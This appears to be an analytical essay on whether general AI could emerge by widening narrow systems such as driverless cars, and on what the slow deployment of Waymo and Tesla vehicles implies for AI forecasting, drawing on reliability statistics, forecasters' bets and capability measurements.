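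Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that moves to top technology firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 258,000 published worldwide in 2024, but the loss is probably concentrated among strong researchers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised authors' chance of joining a top firm within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared with similar authors whose papers were rejected.

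Universities have also lost professors, who teach as well as do research. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a count by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 211 AI faculty who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 62 of them to found start-ups.

The most recent figures on new graduates are less one-sided. In the United States and Canada, 280 new AI PhDs went to industry in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who stayed in academia rose from 79 to 145, according to Stanford HAI. Industry's share fell from 77% to 63%, as Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) points out. The institute's online summary says the share "stayed flat", but that describes only the number. The share fell even though companies were offering some new PhDs seven-figure salaries by 2025 (Sternlicht, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, 2025).

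### Do universities still matter for general capability?

There is a strong case that academic researchers now matter much less. They can't afford the largest training runs, and some improvements may be visible only at that size. Companies also publish less about their methods, so academics often study models without knowing how developers trained them. Academics might even invent a method as important as attention after a company has already been using it for a year.

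But universities and non-profit institutes still produce useful work on general models. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights. Stanford HAI reports that it did about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data. The benchmarks are not a full comparison, but the result suggests that a non-profit can still make progress by working on data, which takes fewer processors. Academics are also still developing ways to measure general systems, such as the reliability tests that Rabanser and colleagues published in 2026.

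Universities are strongest in training people. The National Academies call the education of students the most common form of technology transfer, and a company that hires a new PhD still depends on the university that trained her. A professor's departure therefore does damage beyond the lost papers, because it also reduces the number of researchers companies can later hire.

The evidence on methods is harder to interpret. The company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, while direct preference optimization, which many developers adopted, came from Stanford. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the leading American companies' 2026 models, because those companies no longer publish how they build them.

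## The argument over widening a working narrow system

In 2012, people on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI risk, argued about whether general AI would come from universities or from working products. The post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* responded to "recent" funding of $15 million for Vicarious, a start-up that wanted to build software that thinks and learns like a person. Good Ventures (2012) announced the funding on 21 August, so the post dates from then or soon afterwards. The post expressed fear that investors would put hundreds of millions of dollars into such projects with little thought for safety.

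One commenter, apparently a user called billswift, thought a working general AI was more likely to come from expanding a working driverless car than from "an academic program somewhere". Someone answered that the driverless car had itself come from an academic programme.

The answer is right about the history, but the car's origin doesn't settle whether anybody can widen it. So far, neither route has produced general AI by itself. Companies built the broadest systems, partly with methods from universities, and no part of them is known to have come from a working robotaxi. Vicarious moved from general intelligence to factory robots, and Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo, bought it in 2022.

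### Evolution and the fish brain

Another commenter defended the driverless-car route by pointing to evolution, which seems to have produced general intelligence by adding narrow abilities one after another. A spider's intelligence is much narrower than a rat's. Later in the thread, someone described the human brain as a fish brain with modules haphazardly attached.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had been building robots on nearly this principle since 1986. He gave them layers of control and got each layer working before he added the next:

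1. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby.
2. The next made it wander, by choosing a new direction from time to time.
3. A third picked out a distant place and steered towards it.

A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so if the third layer failed, the robot still avoided the wall. Brooks planned further layers for recognising objects and making plans. In a 1991 essay, *Intelligence without Representation*, he pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish, and only about half a billion more to reach people. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and move well.

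The approach worked for simple behaviour. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, but nobody got such a robot to reason and talk by adding layers. The philosopher David Kirsh had predicted trouble in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), because many human tasks need concepts and not just better reactions. Brooks's work is the nearest thing to an engineering test of the evolutionary argument, and the result counts against that argument, though not decisively, since his group designed the layers by hand and had very little computing power.

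One reply on LessWrong was that Legoland consists of bricks, but nobody could derive it by generalising a single blue brick. Another was that evolution doesn't work as engineers do and took three million years. The real figure is much larger, since vertebrates are about 500 million years old, and this strengthens the reply.

A better objection to the analogy is that natural selection acts on many abilities at once. A fish that swims well but can't find food or avoid predators leaves no descendants. Engineers, however, judge a robotaxi only by how it drives, so nothing in its development rewards abilities that don't help with driving.

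Evolution also probably did not work mostly by adding modules. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The step from monkey to human may therefore have been closer to enlarging an existing design. The modular view has some support, since brains do have specialised areas, such as those for recognising faces. But if the change came largely from enlargement, evolution is a better precedent for scaling up a flexible network than for adding skills to a car.

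### How much of the world a driver needs

Billswift's side had a second argument, which doesn't depend on biology. A narrow job is part of a complicated world, so somebody will eventually notice that a system could serve its passengers better if it understood their wider concerns, and will extend it.

A sceptic replied that a car needs to model only part of the world to drive. A company that wants to predict where its customers are going can track their habits or their phones, without working out the economic and psychological reasons for each trip. The sceptic contrasted this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be generating what it observes. AIXI would be extremely general, but no computer can run it, and a taxi company has no use for a system like it.

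The record of driverless cars supports the claim that better service requires wider understanding. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no set response for. Flooded streets, closed lanes and school buses were examples in 2026. Growth increases the need for wider understanding. Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week, so a problem that comes up once in 100,000 rides happens about five times a week, often where someone can film it.

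The company won't necessarily build the understanding into the car. A person can easily answer five calls a week. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports Waymo's confirmation that it has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or one for about 43. Detailed maps also leave the car with less to work out from what it sees. And a Level 4 service can avoid conditions it handles badly, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

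When Waymo wanted its software to have broader understanding, it used vision-language models that had learned from general data. General AI met part of that need and people met another part, without the driving system itself becoming broader.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, evidently also believes that driving needs limited intelligence. According to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026), he says that the AI4 computer in current cars is enough for "superhuman driving" and that the next chip will go to the Optimus robot. His claim is weak evidence because Tesla has many owners of AI4 cars who would like to hear this, and owners of the previous computer were once led to expect unsupervised driving, which that computer can't support.

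### Modules and a supervisor

One LessWrong commenter thought that narrow AI couldn't improve gradually, because its builders would eventually run into mathematical problems they couldn't solve. Someone replied that the builders could add a parallel module for each new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate between the modules, citing Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986).

Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, argued that a mind consists of many small agents, none of which is intelligent. To build a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others that choose a place, add a block or decide whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks calls on others that find, grasp and place them.

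Minsky also explained how such a mind grows. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually say there is more water, because it looks taller. Older children know the amount is the same. In Minsky's explanation, the older child has agents for height and for width, and a new manager that overrides both when they conflict. The manager then uses a third agent, which records that nobody added any water. He named the general idea Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways of managing skills the child already has.

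This makes the supervisor the hard part. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar complaint without mentioning Minsky. Suppose the car has modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar. If somebody then wants to talk to it, an engineer has to write a conversation module, and the driving module doesn't make that any easier.

Most of the evidence supports this complaint. Each adviser built on MYCIN's engine needed new rules, and CALO's builders found it hard to join separate learning modules. A network trained to steer was of little use for controlling a robot hand. Waymo now calls its industry's separate modules "modular spaghetti", even though they were all built for driving.

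Supervision works within a single job. Waymo's checking layer can reject a planned path, and a second program, the Waymo Critic, searches recordings and simulations for bad driving, from illegal turns to uncomfortable braking. Both can apply a standard because engineers can define a collision or a harsh stop. A supervisor choosing between finishing a conversation and watching a pan on the stove has no such standard. It needs enough knowledge of both activities to determine which matters more, and a system with that knowledge is already fairly general.

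General supervisors that direct narrow modules are now common in another form. Language models call calculators, search engines and other programs, and the model that completed the cone course in *DrivingBench* steered through an existing driver-assistance program. Minsky's picture describes this arrangement quite well, but the model learned its broad abilities mainly from text, and none of them from the narrow driving program.

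A commenter in the thread objected that a driving program lacks the agency and introspection a general AI would need. That now looks mistaken, at least about agency. GPT-3 was much more general than a robotaxi, even though it only continued text, while a robotaxi pursues a destination through changing traffic.

### Parts that others could use

The most accurate prediction on LessWrong may have been a one-line comment that narrow AIs were unlikely to generalise into general AI but contained parts people could use to build it. Most of the cases examined so far fit that prediction.

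People in the thread still disagreed about how useful the parts were. One commenter, who admitted to little experience of machine learning, said that most of the work in an applied project went into converting its particular inputs into a form a standard algorithm could use, and that none of this work would help with other inputs. Another pointed to a recent paper that had applied one new method to both pictures and sentences, probably the 2011 work on recursive neural networks by Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford.

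The sceptic's description of applied work was accurate in 2012 but soon became outdated. Within months of the post, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest using features it had learned from the pixels. As networks took over preparing inputs, more of each project could be reused elsewhere.

Another commenter dismissed the danger from driverless cars but was slightly worried about machine learning at hedge funds. The AI company DeepSeek did later grow out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund supplied money and processors, but none of its trading programs became a language model.

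### Sutton and Drexler

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building intelligence out of hand-made parts. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he says that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and search and learning, two general methods that use more computation, overtake these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

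The history of speech recognition supports Sutton in the long run, but he oversimplifies it. He says that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won DARPA's speech competition in the 1970s, but Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets, had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. In driving, the hand-designed RALPH system crossed America, and neural networks took decades to catch up. An engineer with three years of funding may therefore be right to choose a method that will be overtaken decades later.

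Sutton's argument counts against adding modules by hand, but not against widening a driving system trained by general methods, and Waymo has moved in that direction. The company says that fewer, larger models let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant, and that these models benefit from the same scaling as language models. However, Waymo has kept its maps, three kinds of sensor and a separate safety check, all of which give the car something it would otherwise have to learn.

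Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different way to get breadth from narrow systems. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Some of them do parts of AI development, such as collecting data, training networks and testing them. If a customer needs something that no existing service does, the development services build a new one, so the collection as a whole can do almost anything even though no single service can.

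Drexler's proposal preserves part of the argument for widening, because a driving service could belong to a collection of AI services without learning anything else. But the generality would lie in the process that develops the services, and the driving service would be one product of that process rather than its starting point.

Language models have so far been evidence against Drexler's picture of separate services, at least for work with text. GPT-3 translated, summarised and did some arithmetic without anyone building a service for each. Developers such as DeepSeek do train specialist models, but then distil them into one. Driving systems have stayed separate, and several laboratories now say they aim to automate AI development, so Drexler may still be right about parts of the economy.

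### Many small advances or a few large ones

If general capability comes from thousands of modest improvements, work on narrow products should bring it closer, but if it depends on a few deep ideas, a company could improve a driverless car for decades without finding them. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, though their main subject was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly.

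Robin Hanson thought that intelligence consists largely of knowing many things and having many moderately useful tools. He expected companies to trade these or copy them from one another, so no project would get far ahead. He admired Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since the 1980s. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the design of a mind mattered far more, and that a small group with the right insights might get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as human brains, yet only humans have built rockets. Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because language let them share and accumulate what they learned.

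Later events partly support both sides. The transformer accounts for a large estimated share of the computing saved by better algorithms, which supports the view that progress comes from a few large ideas. But a transformer needs an enormous amount of human writing to be useful, and several companies have reached similar levels by copying one another's methods, as Hanson would expect. The hand-entered knowledge he favoured did badly. The idea of a small group succeeding alone also fared badly, because training a leading model costs far more than such a group could pay.

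Neither view gives much support to the driverless-car route to general AI. Even on Hanson's account, improvements accumulate across a whole economy, and there is no particular reason to expect them to accumulate in a car. The commenter who expected narrow AI to reach a mathematical limit was also partly right, since better counting never made a trigram model general.

### Waymo's "false summit"

In August 2026, Waymo argued against a much smaller kind of widening. It called "simply improving" a driver-assistance system until it drives by itself a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo argued that full self-driving needs a purpose-built system and experience of driving with no person in the car, and that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace that experience.

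This kind of driver assistance is Level 2 on the scale that puts Waymo's cars at Level 4. The system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver remains responsible for the car, as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains.

Tesla takes the opposite approach to Waymo. It sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving, trains it on recordings from customers' cars, and expects each new version to need less supervision. Unlike Waymo, Tesla relies on cameras alone.

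Waymo and Tesla would both profit from being right. Waymo has spent more than fifteen years on purpose-built cars and would like regulators and investors to think there is no cheaper way. Tesla had 1.7 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If all of them paid the monthly price of $99, Tesla would take in about $2 billion a year. Some paid upfront instead. Musk's pay award includes a target of 10 million subscriptions. Quartz's *Tesla AI department told to prepare for 'hardest year' of their lives* reports that the award and much of Tesla's valuation depend on robotaxis and humanoid robots.

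Waymo's evidence is its own record. When it made the claim, it had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, while Tesla had driven 380,000, according to Motori Magazine's *Tesla presenta FSD v15 e aggiorna i piani per Optimus*. The gap shows that Waymo's approach works, but not that Tesla's doesn't, because Tesla started carrying passengers without supervision much later, and by the end of September its total had risen to nearly 2 million. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of driverless cars, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to compare death rates, which is more than even Waymo had driven.

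Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had a separate reason to distrust driver assistance. In 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways, and filmed some of them using their phones or napping. The footage is a good argument against relying on an inattentive person as the backup, but it shows little about how far the software can improve.

Waymo's claim also depends heavily on the word "simply". Head Topics' *TESLA schlägt die technologische Brücke zur humanoiden Robotik* (2026) summarises a note in which the bank Nomura says that the network in Tesla's November release has about 10 billion weights, ten times as many as its predecessor. That is closer to a replacement than an improvement. Tesla claims that drivers now have to intervene only a twenty-fifth as often. If they used to intervene once every 1,000 miles, they would now intervene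 once every 25,000. Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Most interventions don't prevent a crash, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a car can need intervention 25 times less often and still need a driver.

Waymo is sceptical of another shortcut. Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?* reports the company's argument that an ever more powerful AI model won't solve driving by itself, since even the best models make errors that are hard to predict, and a wrong answer in traffic can injure someone. Both this argument and the "false summit" are about reliability. If Tesla succeeds, it will have made a system much better at a job it already does. That would be impressive and would refute Waymo, but it would not be an example of a driving system becoming capable of other tasks.

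Tesla's attempt to use the same technology in Optimus is closer to what billswift had in mind, but the early signs don't suggest that Tesla is simply extending the driving network. Nomura says the cars and the robot share a vision system that learned from millions of internet videos, which would make it a general base for both products. Musk says Optimus has no fleet like the cars' to collect training data. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that 10,000 to 20,000 robots will therefore practise tasks themselves. If driving data had taught the network how to handle objects, Tesla would have less need for that many robots.

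### What nobody has tried

No one has directly tested the claim that started the LessWrong argument. To do so, a company would have to take the trained network from a leading driverless car, train it further on tasks unrelated to driving, and compare it with a network of equal size that was first trained on ordinary video and then received the same further training. The small studies of mixed training give little reason to expect the driving network to do better, but they used research models and far less driving data than Waymo or Tesla has.

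We also don't know what strong commercial pressure would do. Most driverless-car companies had little reason to widen their systems, but Tesla now has a reason to, because it wants to sell both cars and robots.

The argument from modules also assumes that a general supervisor can emerge from arbitrating among narrow modules, which nobody has shown. Engineers have put narrow programs under a general model, but that model already existed. Brooks's robots were never developed far enough to test the assumption. A modern attempt with learned layers would be more informative than further argument from the example of fish.

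Tesla's dispute with Waymo may be settled sooner. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that customers' cars might drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only in areas where Tesla already runs its robotaxis. Those robotaxis mostly avoid highways and the more complicated parts of cities. Success under these limits would count against Waymo's claim, but the companies could probably both argue that they had been right.

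## What the slow arrival of driverless cars implies for AI forecasts

Forecasters have used the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence about when general AI will arrive. Dickmanns's group had a vehicle driving itself along an empty motorway in the 1980s, yet in late 2026 Waymo's taxis served only 15 American cities. The forecasters argue that if one job took this long, a system that can do almost any job must be far off.

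### Brooks's lower bound

Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots, gave the simplest version of the argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in 2019. He reasoned that an AI with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, but a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence, so general AI can't arrive before self-driving cars. He took his date from Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's project, who had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". On that timeline, general AI would arrive no earlier than about 2049. Brooks himself expected it much later, and was giving the year 2300 in his talks.

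The logic is sound as far as it goes. If every general AI can drive, then for any year

P(general AI exists by then) ≤ P(some machine can drive by then)

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine will drive as well as a person by 2040 can't consistently think there is a 40% chance of general AI by then.

The date is questionable. A reader's comment under the essay quotes another interview, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in of 30 to 50 years. Replacing the cars on the road would take decades even if the software were perfect tomorrow, so a long phase-in doesn't show when machines will be able to drive. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere in any conditions.

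Even if Brooks is right about that, the right-hand side of the inequality covers every way of solving driving, including general AI. Suppose a laboratory scales up language models until, in 2035, one of them can do anything a person can. That model could drive, so the inequality would hold even if every specialised car company had failed by then. Slow progress at car companies limits how soon general AI can arrive only if general methods don't offer a faster route to driving.

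Brooks's shorter-term forecasts did fairly well. When Elon Musk's comments led people to expect a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that none would be carrying the public without a safety driver at the end of that year. He also expected autonomy to depend on changes to the roads, but that has mostly not happened. Waymo's cars use ordinary streets, though they rely on detailed maps.

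### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, used driving as a case study for general AI in a January 2024 essay. In October 2025 he explained the comparison at length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014 he had taken a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the product was close, but it still took a long time.

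His explanation is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work again. He thinks Tesla added two or three nines during his five years there, or roughly one every two years. At that rate, a system that works 90% of the time needs another eight years to reach 99.999%.

Karpathy's claim that each extra nine of reliability takes a constant amount of work is an engineer's impression, and he gives no measurements for it. The number of nines also depends on the unit. A car that completes 99.9% of single miles without trouble completes only about 99% of ten-mile trips, so it has three nines per mile but two per trip. But he is clearly right that a good demonstration doesn't show that a system is ready to deploy. A car that fails on one ride in a hundred will impress 99 out of 100 visitors, but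 it is too unreliable for a taxi service.

Karpathy estimates that AI agents need about a decade before they can work like an employee or an intern. He bases this on the slow arrival of driverless cars and about 15 years of watching other people's predictions, and describes it as intuition.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

Each nine also takes ten times as much testing to confirm. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in any given mile, and that one mile's result doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs a clean run so long that a car failing at rate *p* would manage it only 5% of the time:

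(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. For a failure rate of one per million miles, *n* is about 3 million miles, and for one per ten million, it is about 30 million.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need for three kinds of proof, all with 95% confidence:

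| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than people's, if the fleet has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so much larger because measuring the fleet's death rate requires observing enough deaths. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row assumes that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to complete that test. Waymo would need more than 50 years at its mid-2026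 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the first row, but that row requires no deaths. The news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died when another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human figures also include crashes involving blameless drivers. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, because a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far with at most one death. Any further deaths would raise it again.

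*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates and similar ones for using the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, since a fleet would have about a hundred deaths over that distance. But it matters a great deal for very safe cars. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

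Most of the delay came from making the cars good enough, and from the caution of companies and regulators who couldn't be sure that they were. The statistics alone don't explain it, because nobody waited for statistical proof of safety. Waymo was selling driverless rides long before it had the 275 million miles this proof requires, and a few million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries.

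### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, later first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, bet money at even odds that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because nearly everyone disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly met the condition, and he lost.

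Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been a better forecast, but 10% would have been as unreasonable as 60%. He then guessed that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a service in about two and a half years, around the start of 2026. Waymo had a service in 15 cities in late 2026, so his guess seems to have been roughly right, though not all 15 are among the 50 largest.

A lost bet is a small reason to trust someone's other forecasts less. Suppose we think it equally likely that Christiano's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, or that he is too optimistic and they come true 20% of the time. We should then give his next 60% forecast a 40% chance of coming true. If it misses, the odds are two to one that he is too optimistic, because a miss is twice as likely in that case (80% against 40%). We should then give the forecast after that about a 33% chance. The number of bets he lost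 makes no difference, since they all depended on the same event.

In 2023 Christiano gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert. The slow arrival of driverless cars had made him more cautious, but not enough to go below 30%. People who worked on driverless cars had told him that his forecast for the cars was much too optimistic, while the AI researchers whose judgement he most respected thought that 30% was too low. This contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose whom to respect, and people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

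He says most experts were sceptical about driverless cars, contrary to the common story that they were wildly optimistic. He attributes the optimism to headlines, company valuations and Musk. If he is right, the cars' slow arrival is a poor example of expert error, and forecasters have less reason to discount what AI researchers expect.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driving to argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They compare driverless cars with the board-game program AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. The loop took a few hours for AlphaZero but over two decades for cars, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

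Similar delays have occurred in medicine and public administration. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Most systems that make important decisions about individuals, such as those that predict who will commit a crime, still use decades-old statistical methods.

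*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society, with benefits and risks appearing only when people deploy the model. On this view, adoption would be slow even if a laboratory built an extremely capable system next year, so the argument doesn't predict when general capability will arrive.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. Effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. *Lab vs. Life* describes the disagreement more usefully. Some forecasters imagine a laboratory improving its AI in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to need feedback from real use, as Waymo's did. AI research may be the hardest case for their view, since a failed training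 run wastes money but doesn't injure people the way a driverless car's mistake can.

### Work that people can check

Office work differs from driving mainly in that a person can often catch a mistake before it does harm, whereas a passenger can't check a driverless car's braking in advance. If a program makes an error in 1% of the documents it drafts and a reviewer catches 95% of those errors, only 0.05% of the documents go out wrong. The review reduces errors twentyfold, which is more than one of Karpathy's nines, without any improvement in the program.

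Retries help even more when an automatic test can check the results. A program that solves half of a set of programming problems at each attempt would solve more than 99% of them in seven attempts, if the attempts were independent and a reliable test picked out the right answers. Attempts tend to share mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. Christiano makes the same point about people, noting that engineers test their code and think it over, whereas drivers make a long series of quick, irreversible decisions.

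Karpathy agrees that casual programming tolerates errors, but says that a mistake in important software can leak the personal details of millions of people. Some code does carry that risk, and companies will probably keep people in charge of it for longer, but the risk doesn't apply to most office work.

Patel raised three other objections. Much of the time spent developing driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. A car must react within a fraction of a second, so its onboard network has to be small. And a company can serve another copy of a model for far less than the price of another car. Karpathy largely agreed with the last two, but doubted that general models supply common sense as reliably as Patel assumed.

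He also pointed out that the law, insurance and public hostility slow every technology. Protesters have stopped Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he asked what the equivalent would be in an office.

Waymo's recent history gives some support to the objection about perception. Its expansion sped up in the same years that it moved from many separate modules to fewer, larger models. But it also had more cars, more permits and more experience by then, so the speedup can't be credited to the new models alone. The objection about size is getting weaker, if Nomura's estimate of 10 billion weights for Tesla's newest network is right.

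### Hard mathematics and a few cones

The results of 2026 don't fit a scale of difficulty with driving near the bottom, which Brooks seemed to imply when he called driving "a very low bound" on general AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The same model needed two attempts to steer a car around a short course of cones at walking pace, and three other leading models never finished the course.

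Hans Moravec, another roboticist, noticed in the 1980s that machines find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a small child. On that view, driving may be harder for a machine than much of science, so its slow progress is weak evidence about when machines will do that science. Brooks's inequality still holds, because an AI that fails at driving isn't yet fully general, but such an AI can already be superhuman at work worth trillions of dollars.

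Tests of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete alone show both the progress and the gap in reliability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

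If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times its 80% horizon. The actual ratio was nearly 11. The model evidently fails at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length, so nobody can work out its 99% horizon from its 50% horizon.

Both horizons have grown quickly. METR's 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from May 2026, was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can measure. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in the same month that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in about 14 months. If a tenfold longer horizon means roughly a tenth as many failures per hour of work, these models are adding a nine of reliability faster than Karpathy's team did at Tesla. However, METR's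 tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, and an 80% success rate is far below what a driverless taxi needs.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. Assuming general AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

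Forecasters on the website Metaculus were much more optimistic. In July 2026, they estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is demanding, but it excludes driving a taxi, so Brooks's bound barely applies to it. The Metaculus question with the later date requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, while the question with the earlier date requires no robot. The four-year gap between the dates partly reflects how far forecasters expect physical skill to lag behind. None of these figures shows how much weight the forecasters gave to driverless cars.

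### What the precedent still supports

The slow arrival of driverless cars helps forecast when people will let an AI work unsupervised in high-risk jobs, but it is a poor guide to when an AI will first be able to do a task. In these jobs, such as running a power grid or giving an anaesthetic, a mistake does serious harm before anyone can undo it, and rare failures show up only in real use. A forecaster should expect years between an impressive demonstration and routine unsupervised use, even if the system soon makes fewer mistakes than people on average. Waymo's cars, for example, had trouble with closed freeway lanes when they were already in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

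How many years an AI system takes to go from demonstration to everyday use depends partly on how quickly people can find its failures. The 3/*p* rule applies to any repeated task. If somebody can tell which requests went wrong, a service that handles a million requests a day collects three million trials in three days, whereas Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million miles. AI that writes computer-checkable proofs or thoroughly tested programs could therefore come into everyday use within months of a demonstration. Legal advice is harder, because a bad contract may look fine until there is a dispute, and by then thousands of other contracts may contain the same mistake.
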